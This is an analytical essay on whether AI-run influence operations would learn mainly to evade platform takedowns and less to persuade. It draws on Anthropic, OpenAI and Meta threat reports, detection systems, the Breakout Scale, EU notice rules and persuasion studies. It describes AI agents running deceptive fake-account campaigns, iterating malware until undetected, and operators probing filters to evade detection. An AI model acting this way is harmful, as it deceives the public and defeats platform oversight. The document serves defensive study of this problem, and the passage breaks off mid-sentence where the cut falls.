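# Account takedowns and persuasion results as feedback for AI-run influence operations

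## The argument and the background it needs

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Many use social media accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, or websites that pose as local newspapers. The operator, meaning the person, team or AI system that runs the accounts, finds out within days when a platform removes an account, but seldom learns whether the account's posts changed anyone's mind. Some people infer from this that AI-run operations would get better mainly at staying online, and much less at persuading.

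### Operators and the companies that oppose them

The nine cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) give a fair idea of who runs these operations. The operators Anthropic caught using its Claude models included governments, state media, private firms with paying clients, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X to a French advertising agency that backed whichever political side was paying. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister, and used the same routine to promote retail brands. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that Russia, Iran and China remain the three leading sources of foreign networks.

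Platforms can remove a single account or a whole network at once, which is called a takedown. *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta removed 35 accounts run from Iran, and that roughly 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme pages. A network can operate for some time before a platform removes it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on an Iran-linked network that began on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta found it late that year and removed about 300 accounts and pages. Platforms can also demote an account by showing its posts to fewer people, often without telling its owner.

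AI companies work at an earlier stage. Anthropic can see an operation while it is being planned and its material written, but not after the posts go live. It bans the accounts and shares what it has learned with platforms and other companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does much the same. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, including scam and hacking networks. Such a ban does not remove the operator's social media accounts, and it may take away the writing tool only briefly. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after an earlier exposure and also used other companies' AI tools.

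### From an account to a changed mind

An influence operation can change what people do only if several steps succeed in sequence, and the later steps are harder for the operator to observe.

| Link | What has to happen | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | The operator opens or buys an account | Everything: the account works or it does not |
| Survival | The account stays up | Nearly everything: the operator can log in and look |
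| Reach | The platform shows the posts to people | View and follower counts, but often not a demotion |
| Exposure | People in the intended audience take the message in | Hints, from likes and comments that may come from bots or from the wrong people |
| Attitude change | Some of those people think differently as a result | Almost nothing, without a survey or an experiment |
| Behaviour | Some of them vote, protest or stay at home as a result | Public totals, such as election results, but not the operation's share in them |

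The last two links make up the persuasion outcome, which is a change the operation caused in what people believe or do. It is difficult to show that the operation caused the change. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened anyway. On that view, platform metrics are useful only so far as they help to estimate that change.

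In *On Disinformation*, Wanless (2020) listed what such an estimate needs: a baseline, a reason to connect the action to a specific change, and a way to track that change within the audience. Operators often have none of these. Her example is Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative who said his team had worked on presidential elections in nine countries. He judged his success partly by how fast the rumours he planted spread. That measures reach, but it doesn't show whether the rumours changed votes, because voters have many other reasons for voting as they do.

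### The Breakout Scale

Outside investigators have the same trouble, and they have settled on a substitute. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network analysis firm Graphika, proposed a six-category scale of how far an operation has spread. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out the categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
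3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the scale. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One and the French agency's news sites in Category Two. In October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

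An investigator can assign a Breakout Scale category on the day of discovery, using public evidence of where the content spread. This is the scale's great strength, but relying on that evidence also means it cannot measure persuasion. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, analysts can use it "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". Category Six comes closest to measuring an effect, but a call for violence qualifies even if nobody acts on it.

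The ratings can overstate or understate an operation's effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a campaign in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category Four because Argentinian news sites had carried some of its articles. Anthropic gave only a Category Two to a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. That network had copied a real activist's Telegram account and used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. Those private chats with an apparent friend are as likely as anything else in Anthropic's nine operations to have changed someone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the general criticism that the scale suits operations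 that seek to go viral but falls short for those that never aimed for wide exposure.

### The argument, step by step

The argument about AI-run operations has no canonical author. In its plainest form it runs:

1. When a platform removes an account, the operator learns of it quickly and clearly.
2. When an operation changes minds, or fails to, the operator learns of it slowly and through a great deal of noise, if at all.
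3. A learner improves most at the tasks on which its feedback is fast and clear.
4. An AI system that runs an influence operation is a learner of this kind.
5. So AI-run operations would improve mainly at avoiding removal, and much less at persuading.

The conclusion is about whether a model improves while it runs an influence operation. A model might already be very persuasive when the operator first switches it on, because of how its developer trained it, and that would not affect the argument. The argument also doesn't show how much influence such operations have now. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

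A hacking case in Anthropic's report fits the argument almost perfectly. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software, and rebuild the software until none did. Each check gave a yes or no answer, and the agents could check repeatedly before the group used the software on a target. An operator of fake accounts can't test this way, because the platform judges accounts that are already live and removes the ones it detects. So even takedowns, which the argument treats as a clear signal, may be much harder to learn from than the hackers' checks were.

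### Five properties of a signal

A feedback signal is anything an operator observes after acting that could guide the next action. "Fast and clear" combines several properties, and a signal can have some without the others.

*Delay* is the time between the action and the observation. View counts start to move within minutes, while an election may be years away.

*Noise* is variation in the signal that is unrelated to how good the action was. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from a Russian content farm drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It thought the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main reason. An operator who judged the writing by those view counts would have learned very little about writing. When there is more noise, an operator needs more observations to tell whether a difference in results reflects the quality of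 the action.

*Credit assignment* is working out which of many actions caused a result. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work against influence operations, told reporters that operations like the Iran-linked one often build credibility and relationships first and introduce their political messages later. If a follower is persuaded after months of this, no single post caused the change. Takedowns raise the same problem, since an account may have taken a hundred actions before the platform removed it.

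*Cost per observation* is what the operator gives up to get one reading of the signal. Checking a view counter is free, a survey costs money for each respondent, and with a takedown the operator loses the account.

The last property is *fit with the operator's real goal*. Much of what operators watch is a proxy, something easy to measure that they use in place of that goal. The most common proxy is engagement, the visible reactions to a post such as views, likes, shares and comments. A proxy can be far removed from the goal, as with a platform in Anthropic's report that an Istanbul company sold for use in Malaysian elections. Its dashboards tracked the likes and views that its own thousand or so fake accounts produced, and a user could set how many artificial views each target should get. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. These counts are quick and easy to collect,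 but they give the operator no information about voters.

Persuasion is not every operator's real goal, which complicates the argument. An operation that persuades no one may still give its customer what they wanted to see. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian operators whom OpenAI rated Category Five used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. People in that position may care more about pleasing the superior than persuading the public, and they get the superior's reaction promptly.

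### Four ways an AI-run operation could learn

Software gets better at a job only if some mechanism carries lessons from one attempt to the next. At least four mechanisms could do this.

In the simplest case, people revise the system's instructions. OpenAI banned an account, probably Russian, whose user generated articles about African politics and sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback from a manager. Here the manager learns, but the model does not change.

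The system can also keep notes and read them before its next task. Members of the network aligned with the People's Mojahedin used a shared AI agent with long-term memory files, which they filled over time with banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents instead worked out for themselves what succeeded and copied their teammates' successful approaches.

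Automated testing of variants is a third way. Software publishes several versions of a message, compares the results and keeps the most successful one, much as advertisers do. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments proposed something similar in a work report, with repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. The same work report discussed at length how to keep accounts safe from the platform, so this operator, at least, meant to learn about audiences and enforcement together.

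Reinforcement learning makes the deepest change because it alters the model itself. It trains the model by trial and error to raise a numerical score, called the reward, and usually takes a great many scored attempts. Where asking people for each score would be too slow, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. An operator also needs to be able to retrain the model, which someone who only types requests into Claude or ChatGPT cannot do. Anthropic describes no use of reinforcement learning in any of its nine influence cases.

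Of these, the argument applies most strongly to reinforcement learning, if the operator can quantify takedowns but not persuasion. A system trained this way learns only from what the reward measures. A manager who revises instructions can also draw on local knowledge, a newspaper or a hunch, and can learn something from a single takedown.

Most documented operations are still some way from that point, because people run them and use AI to help. Meta told Axios that it finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, but OpenAI observed in its 2025 report that operators were fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the operators used ChatGPT mostly for posts promoting a sham research institute. The institute's website consisted largely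 of articles copied from elsewhere.

An influence operation can be highly automated without learning anything. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce invented news in fixed batches, and a second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. Scheduling that far ahead leaves little room to react to anything.

The clearest exception so far is a set of campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel, which Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for the New York Times in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*. In these campaigns, hundreds of AI agents opened the fake accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated the messages with minimal human involvement. The campaigns were crude, but they ran on Chinese models that anyone may download and modify, so operators like these could in principle use all four ways of learning,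 including reinforcement learning.

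## What a takedown tells the operator

A takedown counts as clear feedback in this argument because the operator can hardly miss that the account has stopped working. But a failed login shows only that the platform acted. To keep the next account up for longer, the operator also needs to know what gave this one away. Platforms seldom disclose this, and they sometimes withhold it deliberately.

### From suspicion to removal

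*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that Facebook used at the time against spammers, password thieves and fake accounts. It checked everything users did on the site, about 25 billion actions a day. For each action it gathered facts such as the user's internet address, how often a link had appeared in the past hour and whether recipients had marked the sender's messages as spam. Programs called classifiers turned these facts into scores, and analysts wrote rules that set the response based on the scores. In one example, a message with a link went to the spam folder if the sender looked fake enough and the link looked bad enough.

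Platforms often remove influence networks after a slow investigation. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) credits the removals of early 2026 to behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which looks for connections between accounts. Meta removes these networks for deception and coordination, whatever they post, and designs its detection to work however convincing their AI-written material becomes. If that description is right, an operator learns little about writing from a takedown, because better posts would not have prevented it. An operator whose accounts keep disappearing has to change how the accounts behave and connect to one another.

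Once a platform suspects an account it can respond in several ways, and some are much easier for the operator to see than others.

| Response | What the company does | What the operator sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | Refuses a single post, message or advertisement | Usually a rejection | Within moments, or after a review |
| Identity check | Asks the user to prove who they are before going on | The request, which also works as a warning | At once |
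| Demotion | Shows the account's posts to fewer people | Perhaps lower view counts | Often never for certain |
| Suspension | Locks or deletes one account | A failed login | At the next login |
| Network removal | Removes every account it has linked to the operation | Many failed logins together, and sometimes a public report | At the next login; the report may take months |
| Ban from an AI service | Closes the account that wrote the material | A failed login there, while the social media accounts stay up | At the next login |

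*An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) explains why demotion is the hardest of these to detect. A suspension ends all views, likes and comments, so almost anyone with an audience soon notices. A demotion only reduces them, and they also fall when followers lose interest, rivals post more or the platform changes its ranking for everybody. Most platforms give users only total counts, which can't separate these causes. Researchers with large datasets have detected some drastic demotions, but a platform could make its demotions gradual and so harder to detect. An operator with falling view counts therefore can't tell whether the platform is suppressing the posts or the audience finds them dull, and so doesn't know whether to work on hiding the operation or on writing better posts.

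### How soon the news arrives

The operator learns of a suspension at the next login, but the mistake that exposed the account may have happened long before. The longer accounts last, the more actions come between the mistake and the suspension. Two studies of Twitter, now X, show in detail how long accounts lasted, though both are more than a decade old.

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined 1.8 billion tweets with links, collected over seven months, and found that Twitter had suspended 1.1 million of the 32.8 million accounts that sent them. According to the abstract, Twitter removed 77% of the spam accounts it identified within a day of their first tweet. The median account had sent 13 tweets and gained two followers. Operators therefore got fast feedback on most of the accounts Twitter caught, but the paper estimated that Twitter was catching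 only 37% of spam accounts overall, and that 6% of the accounts still active also belonged to spammers. Together, the 77% and 37% rates imply that out of every 1,000 spam accounts, Twitter suspended roughly 285 within a day and 85 later, and missed 630. Campaigns also outlived their accounts, and one that used 16,000 accounts ran for the full seven months.

An influence operation's accounts have to pass for people, so link spammers are a poor model for them. Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues (2014) tested a closer match in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*. They created 120 automated accounts with names, photographs and biographies, and assigned each to one of three groups of 200 real users. Half the accounts were more active than the rest. Separately, half only reposted other people's tweets, while the other half also posted text from a simple statistical generator.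 Over 30 days, Twitter suspended 38 accounts and left 82 up, which is 68% (the paper gives 69%). The accounts drew 4,999 follows and 2,128 replies, mentions and other interactions in that time.

This result converts into a removal rate, the chance that an account still active today is removed by tomorrow. If that chance *r* was the same for every account on every day, then

(1 − *r*)³⁰ = 82/120, so *r* ≈ 1.3% a day.

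At that rate, half of a batch of accounts would still be up after about 55 days. This estimate is rough, partly because the 30 days began ten days after the team created its last account. The count therefore leaves out the accounts' first days, when Twitter caught most of the spammers it ever caught. The risk also differed greatly between accounts, as the next part of this section explains.

Meta's recent reports mostly count removals rather than lifetimes, but individual cases in them suggest that lifetimes vary even more widely. Meta says it typically blocks advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, before anyone sees them. In contrast, the Iran-linked network that Meta removed late in 2025 had spent months on Facebook and Instagram without a takedown. Meta counts this removal as early because the network had not yet built a real audience. The operations that behave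 most like people seem to wait longest for a takedown, and the argument is mainly about those operations.

### What gave the account away

The Twitter experiment shows how hard it is to learn from removals, even with perfect records. Most of the suspended accounts were among the last 30 that Freitas and colleagues created, and they thought Twitter had probably grown suspicious of so many new accounts from one block of internet addresses. Twitter also suspended more of the accounts that posted generated text, which they put down to poor writing. But the paper's chart of all 120 accounts shows that the last 30 were also the 30 that combined generated text with the lower level of activity. Late creation and bad writing largely coincided, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two explanations. The experimenters had chosen everything that varied between accounts. An operator who changes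 ten things from one batch to the next would find it much harder to work out why accounts were removed.

It is harder for an operator to learn what exposed its accounts when a platform removes the whole network at once. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages that belonged to an operation for hire in Israel. A single careless account may have exposed the rest, in which case more than 1,200 removals give the operator information about only one mistake. Meta removed the careful accounts too, so the operator can't find the mistake by comparing removed accounts with surviving ones.

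Sometimes the cause of a takedown lies outside the operation. Many operators buy their accounts, and the seller may already have exposed them to detection. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) studied this trade. Boing Boing (2013) reports that after a mass suspension by Twitter, the researchers ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten sellers with the largest stocks, and 90% no longer worked when delivered. A customer would have learned something about the seller but nothing about how to post. The trade is still large. In 2026 Meta acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, and judged that someone was probably ageing them for later use.

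Platforms also add noise to this feedback. Stein and colleagues describe a holdout group: Facebook deliberately left alone a small share of the accounts caught by a rule, so that it could compare them with the others and see how well the rule worked. Two accounts that did exactly the same thing could therefore be treated differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten content removals was a mistake, and Meta says a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the following quarter. An operator who lost posts at that time might have drawn the wrong lessons. These figures cover posts and other content, but the 2011 Twitter study looked at whole accounts and found no innocent users among those suspended. Spammers owned 93% of them, and the rest had engaged in aggressive marketing or following.

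An operator can't easily make up for this by studying accounts that other operators have lost. Chowdhury (2020) examined 2.4 million accounts that Twitter had purged, and noted that their characteristics weren't public and that there was no easy way to collect them. Goldstein (2024) makes a similar complaint about Meta in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*. Independent researchers can see which accounts the company removed, but they don't know how it found them or what its filters flag.

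Goldstein also reports that when Facebook blocked one of Doppelganger's advertisements, the operators submitted altered versions to see what the filter would let through. The platform judged one item at a time, answered quickly and left the operators free to try again. This is much closer to how Russian hackers tested their software against security products than anything an operator can do with whole accounts, and it weakens the claim that platforms never allow such testing. Operators probably get their clearest lessons in evasion from these small automatic refusals, and learn much less from takedowns.

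### What each lesson costs

An operator loses little when an advertisement is blocked, but the loss from an account takedown depends on what the account had built up. Stein and colleagues valued a fake account by what it could do over its lifetime, so Facebook tried to catch accounts before they became productive. If Facebook succeeded, attackers would have less reason to invest in new ones.

In the Israeli operation, some accounts were much harder to replace than others. The network ran clusters of automated accounts that commented on its main accounts' posts to make them look popular. An operator can replace a commenter in minutes, but replacing a main account also means rebuilding its following. Before Meta removed all of the network's Instagram accounts, about 248,000 accounts followed at least one of them. The stockpile in Pakistan suggests that accounts without followers are cheap and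 plentiful. Followers have to be won again after each takedown, and the operation reaches few people in the meantime.

Takedowns are also a poor measure of the operator's real goal, which is influence. An account that never posts may last for years without persuading anyone. In a more realistic case from Goldstein, a network in India limited who could see its posts, probably to avoid detection, and this also reduced its audience. Survival is necessary for influence, but an operation that learned only from takedowns could become very good at surviving by making itself harder for everyone to find, including the people it wants to persuade.

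### How platforms keep operators guessing

Stein and colleagues treat defence as a contest over time, in a cycle of four phases:

1. **Attack.** The attacker operates freely, because the platform has noticed nothing.
2. **Detect.** The platform has noticed, but is still preparing its response.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker has not yet noticed.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round.

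The attacker has the advantage during the Attack and Detect phases and the platform has it during Defense and Mutate, so Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. It lengthened Defense by hiding its countermeasures from attackers. For example, a suspected password thief could still see their own messages but nobody else could, so a thief who checked them would conclude that the attack was still working.

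To lengthen the Mutate phase, in which attackers adapt to a defense, Facebook chose clues that were expensive to change. Spammers can easily reword a message, but a new internet address for each account costs money and effort. An attacker may therefore know exactly what the platform noticed and still be unable to afford to change it. This point tends to be left out of the argument about AI-run operations, which rests on the assumption that anyone who gets clear feedback on evasion will get better at it.

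Leerssen thinks a platform can't hide a suspension for long, because a user whose engagement drops to zero soon becomes suspicious. He makes an exception for the least popular accounts, and that exception is a large one for influence operations. In the Argentinian campaign that OpenAI exposed, the typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. With so little engagement to begin with, a hidden suspension may look to the operator much like an ordinary week.

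Platforms can also delay removals. Facebook made many decisions within 50 milliseconds because the user was waiting, but the 2011 paper notes that it could delay others and handle them in batches. Although the paper presents batching as an engineering matter, it also hides the reason for a removal, because an operator who loses many accounts on one day can't tell which of the past month's actions was the mistake. Network takedowns have this effect even when nobody intends it, since investigators collect evidence on many accounts and then remove them together.

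Suspending accounts in batches doesn't stop operators from adapting, though. After Twitter's mass suspension in 2013, the account sellers changed their methods and were soon registering new accounts again, Boing Boing reports. A seller who suddenly loses that many accounts knows that something has to change, and a seller who can change everything doesn't need to know which part was at fault.

Published threat reports, by contrast, give operators information. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) analyzes an Iranian operation stage by stage, and the company also posts technical indicators, such as the operations' web addresses, for other defenders to use. An operator can learn from these which of their assets Meta has linked, and sometimes that Meta knows who they are. The reports give much less information about what started the investigation. In the August 2026 report, for instance,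 Meta writes that Iranian operators targeting African audiences had taken some trouble to keep their accounts technically separate. Since Meta found them anyway, the operators can infer that they failed somewhere, but they still don't know where.

Yadav (2021), in *Platform Interventions*, catalogued 92 measures that 14 platforms had announced against influence operations, and suggested that some platforms might be keeping quiet about theirs for fear of tipping off bad actors. Goldstein would still like to see more disclosure. He thinks the reports give other investigators new leads and may deter people who worry that being named by a platform would hurt their reputation.

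### The duty to give reasons

European Union law now limits this secrecy. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a hosting service to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user, including by suspension or demotion, because content is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The statement is due by the date the restriction starts. It must include the measure taken, the facts behind it, the rule or law at issue, any use of automated tools, and how to appeal.

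The platform doesn't have to explain its action to a user if it doesn't know their electronic contact details, if it is carrying out certain official orders, or if it is acting against "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The last exemption doesn't cover political influence operations. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the articles in the Council of the European Union's text, mentions bots and fake accounts as examples of how someone might spread the commercial content. Leerssen reads the exemption in the same way. He points out that legislators could have included political spam, and that their choice of words suggests they thought political speech too sensitive for secret penalties.

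So where the Act applies, a platform must give a fake persona the same notice as a real person. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report used the same routine to praise the energy minister and to promote retail brands. Read literally, the Act would oddly allow a platform to demote the advertising without notice, if it was deceptive and high-volume, but require notice for any demotion of the political posts.

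The reasons given in a notice under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act may not tell an operator much. They must be as precise as is reasonable in the circumstances, enough for the user to appeal, but a platform could probably meet that standard without revealing the clue that exposed the account. Learning of a demotion at all is more useful than the reasons, and this is where the Act adds most, because operators otherwise have no reliable way to detect one. The Act also covers Facebook's old practice of letting suspected accounts keep posting without anyone else seeing the posts, since Recital 55 counts blocking users without their knowledge as a restriction of visibility.

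The Commission also has to publish a database of platforms' decisions and reasons, which platforms should keep up to date without undue delay. An operator could use it and might learn what kinds of violation a platform was acting on that month, but that would not explain why the platform removed a particular account.

### What secrecy costs

Delay has the most obvious drawback, since harmful accounts stay up in the meantime. Stein and colleagues give the example of an attack that affects 1,000 users today and 100,000 tomorrow. They consider a response today that is wrong 2% of the time better than one tomorrow that is wrong 1% of the time. If those rates apply to the users affected, responding today means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. Their example suits password theft, which can spread exponentially within hours. Influence operations usually grow more slowly, so another week of investigation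 may do little harm and may uncover more of the network. There is less time to investigate before an election. Meta removed a Russian network aimed at Hungarian voters ahead of the country's 2026 vote, and removing it a week later would have been of little use to them.

Hidden penalties also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Users can't appeal against a demotion they don't know about, so, as Leerssen points out, this supposedly gentler penalty can be harder to resist than removal. Sex workers, LGBT+ users and climate activists have all accused platforms of demoting them in secret. Leerssen's example is YouTube, which used to leave creators guessing whether it had cut off a video's advertising income. In 2018 it began to show this for each video, which gave honest users a way to hold it to account. Creators found what they saw as inconsistency and discrimination, and protested.

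Leerssen also doubts that platforms need as much secrecy as they claim, because secrecy protects them from bad press as well as from spammers. That suspicion seems fair, but the security reason can still be true. The 2011 paper shows that Facebook's engineers built concealment into their defences to hinder spammers.

A compromise is possible, because a platform can tell users that it has acted against them without revealing how it caught them. An earlier EU regulation on business users already makes this distinction in its rules on search ranking, which let platforms withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. A similar rule for fake accounts would give a wrongly suspended person a notice and an appeal, while an influence operator would learn little more from the notice than from a failed login. Demotion is harder, because the notice itself is the information an operator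 could use. Account removals will also get some outside scrutiny. According to Meta, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, will for the first time examine how it disables accounts.

### How much platforms still remove

All this assumes that platforms enforce their rules, and some have done less of that since 2025. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme, in which more than 90 independent organisations had reviewed posts. A letter that the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) released in August 2026 complains that American users went into the midterm elections without the programme, while Meta reportedly kept such partnerships in other countries. According to the description of a Lawfare podcast with DiResta and two other researchers, platforms have also cut back their integrity teams, cooperation between companies and outside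 experts has broken down, and influence operations have become harder to detect as a result.

The end of fact-checking matters less to this argument than it might seem, because fact-checkers judge whether claims are true, while Meta removes influence networks for deceptive behaviour even if everything they post is accurate. Those removals have continued. The networks in Meta's August 2026 report came from Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, France, Spain and Bulgaria, and the company also describes automatic defences built for particular campaigns. But less information about the removals is reaching the public. Meta's list of its threat reports shows that they appeared quarterly until May 2025, then in December 2025 and March 2026, and Meta now reports twice a year. Operators who study the reports have to wait longer for them, as do outside researchers, who have fewer other sources. Meta used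 to share material on networks with several research groups before removing them, but Goldstein thinks this has slowed because those groups now publish so few reports.

Enforcement varies between platforms. In most places no law requires a platform to remove political influence operations, so each company decides how hard to look for them. Goldstein expects operators to build up their accounts where they are least likely to lose them, and to take fewer precautions there. Many of the networks that Meta removed in 2026 also ran accounts on X, TikTok, YouTube or Telegram, where enforcement may have been different.

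On a platform that removes few accounts, an AI-run operation would have few examples from which to learn to evade removal, and its operator would have little reason to want more. Doppelganger seems to fit this pattern. Goldstein quotes Meta's observation that many of the operation's changes in tactics appeared mainly on Meta's own platforms, while its operators kept using some of their older methods elsewhere on the internet.

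## Why persuasion results are hard to read

Suppose an influence operation posts against a trade deal for three months, and support for the deal falls from 52% to 48% over that period. The operator can't be sure that the posts had any part in the fall. A factory might have closed in the second month, an opposition party might have attacked the deal too, and two polls can differ by that much through chance alone. The posts might even have annoyed some people into backing the deal, so that support would have fallen further without them. A failed login is easier to interpret, because the operator at least knows that the platform acted.

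### What the operator would need to know

The effect of the posts is the difference between two quantities:

effect = support among the people who saw the posts − support among the same people if they had not seen them

Nobody can observe what people who saw the posts would have thought without them. The usual substitute is a comparison group of similar people who didn't see the posts but lived through the same events, such as a factory closure or an opposition campaign. The best way to get such a group is to choose at random who sees the posts. The two groups then differ, on average, only in whether they saw the posts, so the difference between their average opinions estimates the posts' effect.

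Most operators have no control group. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* makes the same point about election campaigns, which can't run a second campaign as a control. An operator could compare people who read the posts with everyone else, but this would usually overstate the posts' effect. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans and mostly favoured Donald Trump. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, found that people who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Readers would therefore have favoured Trump more than non-readers even if the posts had no effect.

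The operator also has to find out what people think. Platforms show reactions to a post, and opinion polls sample the general public, most of whom never saw it. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had to combine two private sources to study the same Russian accounts in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. The polling firm YouGov recruited Twitter users who would answer surveys and share their account names, and Twitter supplied a restricted list of 4,256 accounts that the Agency had run. An operator already has the list of its own accounts but doesn't have the survey data.

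The effect of an influence operation is also hard to separate from the effect of everything else people read. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average person in the study by Eady and colleagues had about 4 posts a day in their feed from the Russian accounts, along with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. If that person's views changed in October, the Russian posts were a small part of what might have changed them.

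Election results can't settle whether AI persuasion works either. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI messages did little in the American midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. That is fair evidence against a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If the advertisements had won the Republicans one point that the polls missed, the polls would have been wrong by five points without them instead of four, and nobody could have told the difference. An operator with one small network among hundreds of other influences would learn even less from the result.

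### How much operations and advertisements change minds

The evidence suggests that persuasion effects are usually small, which makes these measurement problems matter more. A large enough effect would show up even in a poor measurement.

Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and collected the posts that had appeared in their feeds. They checked whether people who had been exposed to more Russian posts had changed their views more. Just 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. On average, exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. On political issues, the estimated relationships were around 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions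 and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

This is useful evidence against a large effect, but it would be nearly worthless as feedback to an operator, because the campaign could have lost its candidate votes or won him 0.78 points, about his margin in Wisconsin. The team acknowledges that the posts were not randomly assigned, that people may not have read the posts in their feeds, and that the results mostly reflect a few heavily exposed Republicans. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have done better.

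Bail and colleagues studied people who had interacted with the Russian accounts, for instance by following them or liking their posts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats twice, about a month apart, in late 2017. Between the surveys, 44 people interacted with one of the accounts for the first time, and the team compared them with 1,106 who never had. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, which included hostility to the other party and the political accounts that people followed. But a simple comparison between groups of those sizes has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The team also found no significant effect in a longer comparison, from 2016 to 2018, which included 213 people who interacted with the accounts but measured only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

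Both teams say the likely explanation is that the Russian accounts mostly reached people whose minds were already made up. But *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found significant changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after the Agency's accounts contacted them. The working paper describes these findings as correlational, so other political events that week may explain the changes.

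Randomised experiments give a clearer answer, and many have tested political advertising. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran experiments in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 campaign. Each week they showed people one or two current campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, and then asked about the candidates. Across 49 political advertisements and 34,000 people, an advertisement improved the rating of the candidate it favoured, or lowered that of the one it attacked, by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero even with this many people. These figures are for a single viewing, and a campaign that shows people many advertisements may achieve more in total. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)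 also found a small effect on vote shares when they tested digital advertisements in a real election, with more than 1.1 million impressions.

AI can do better than this when people pay attention to it. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The attention seems to matter a great deal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three conditions:

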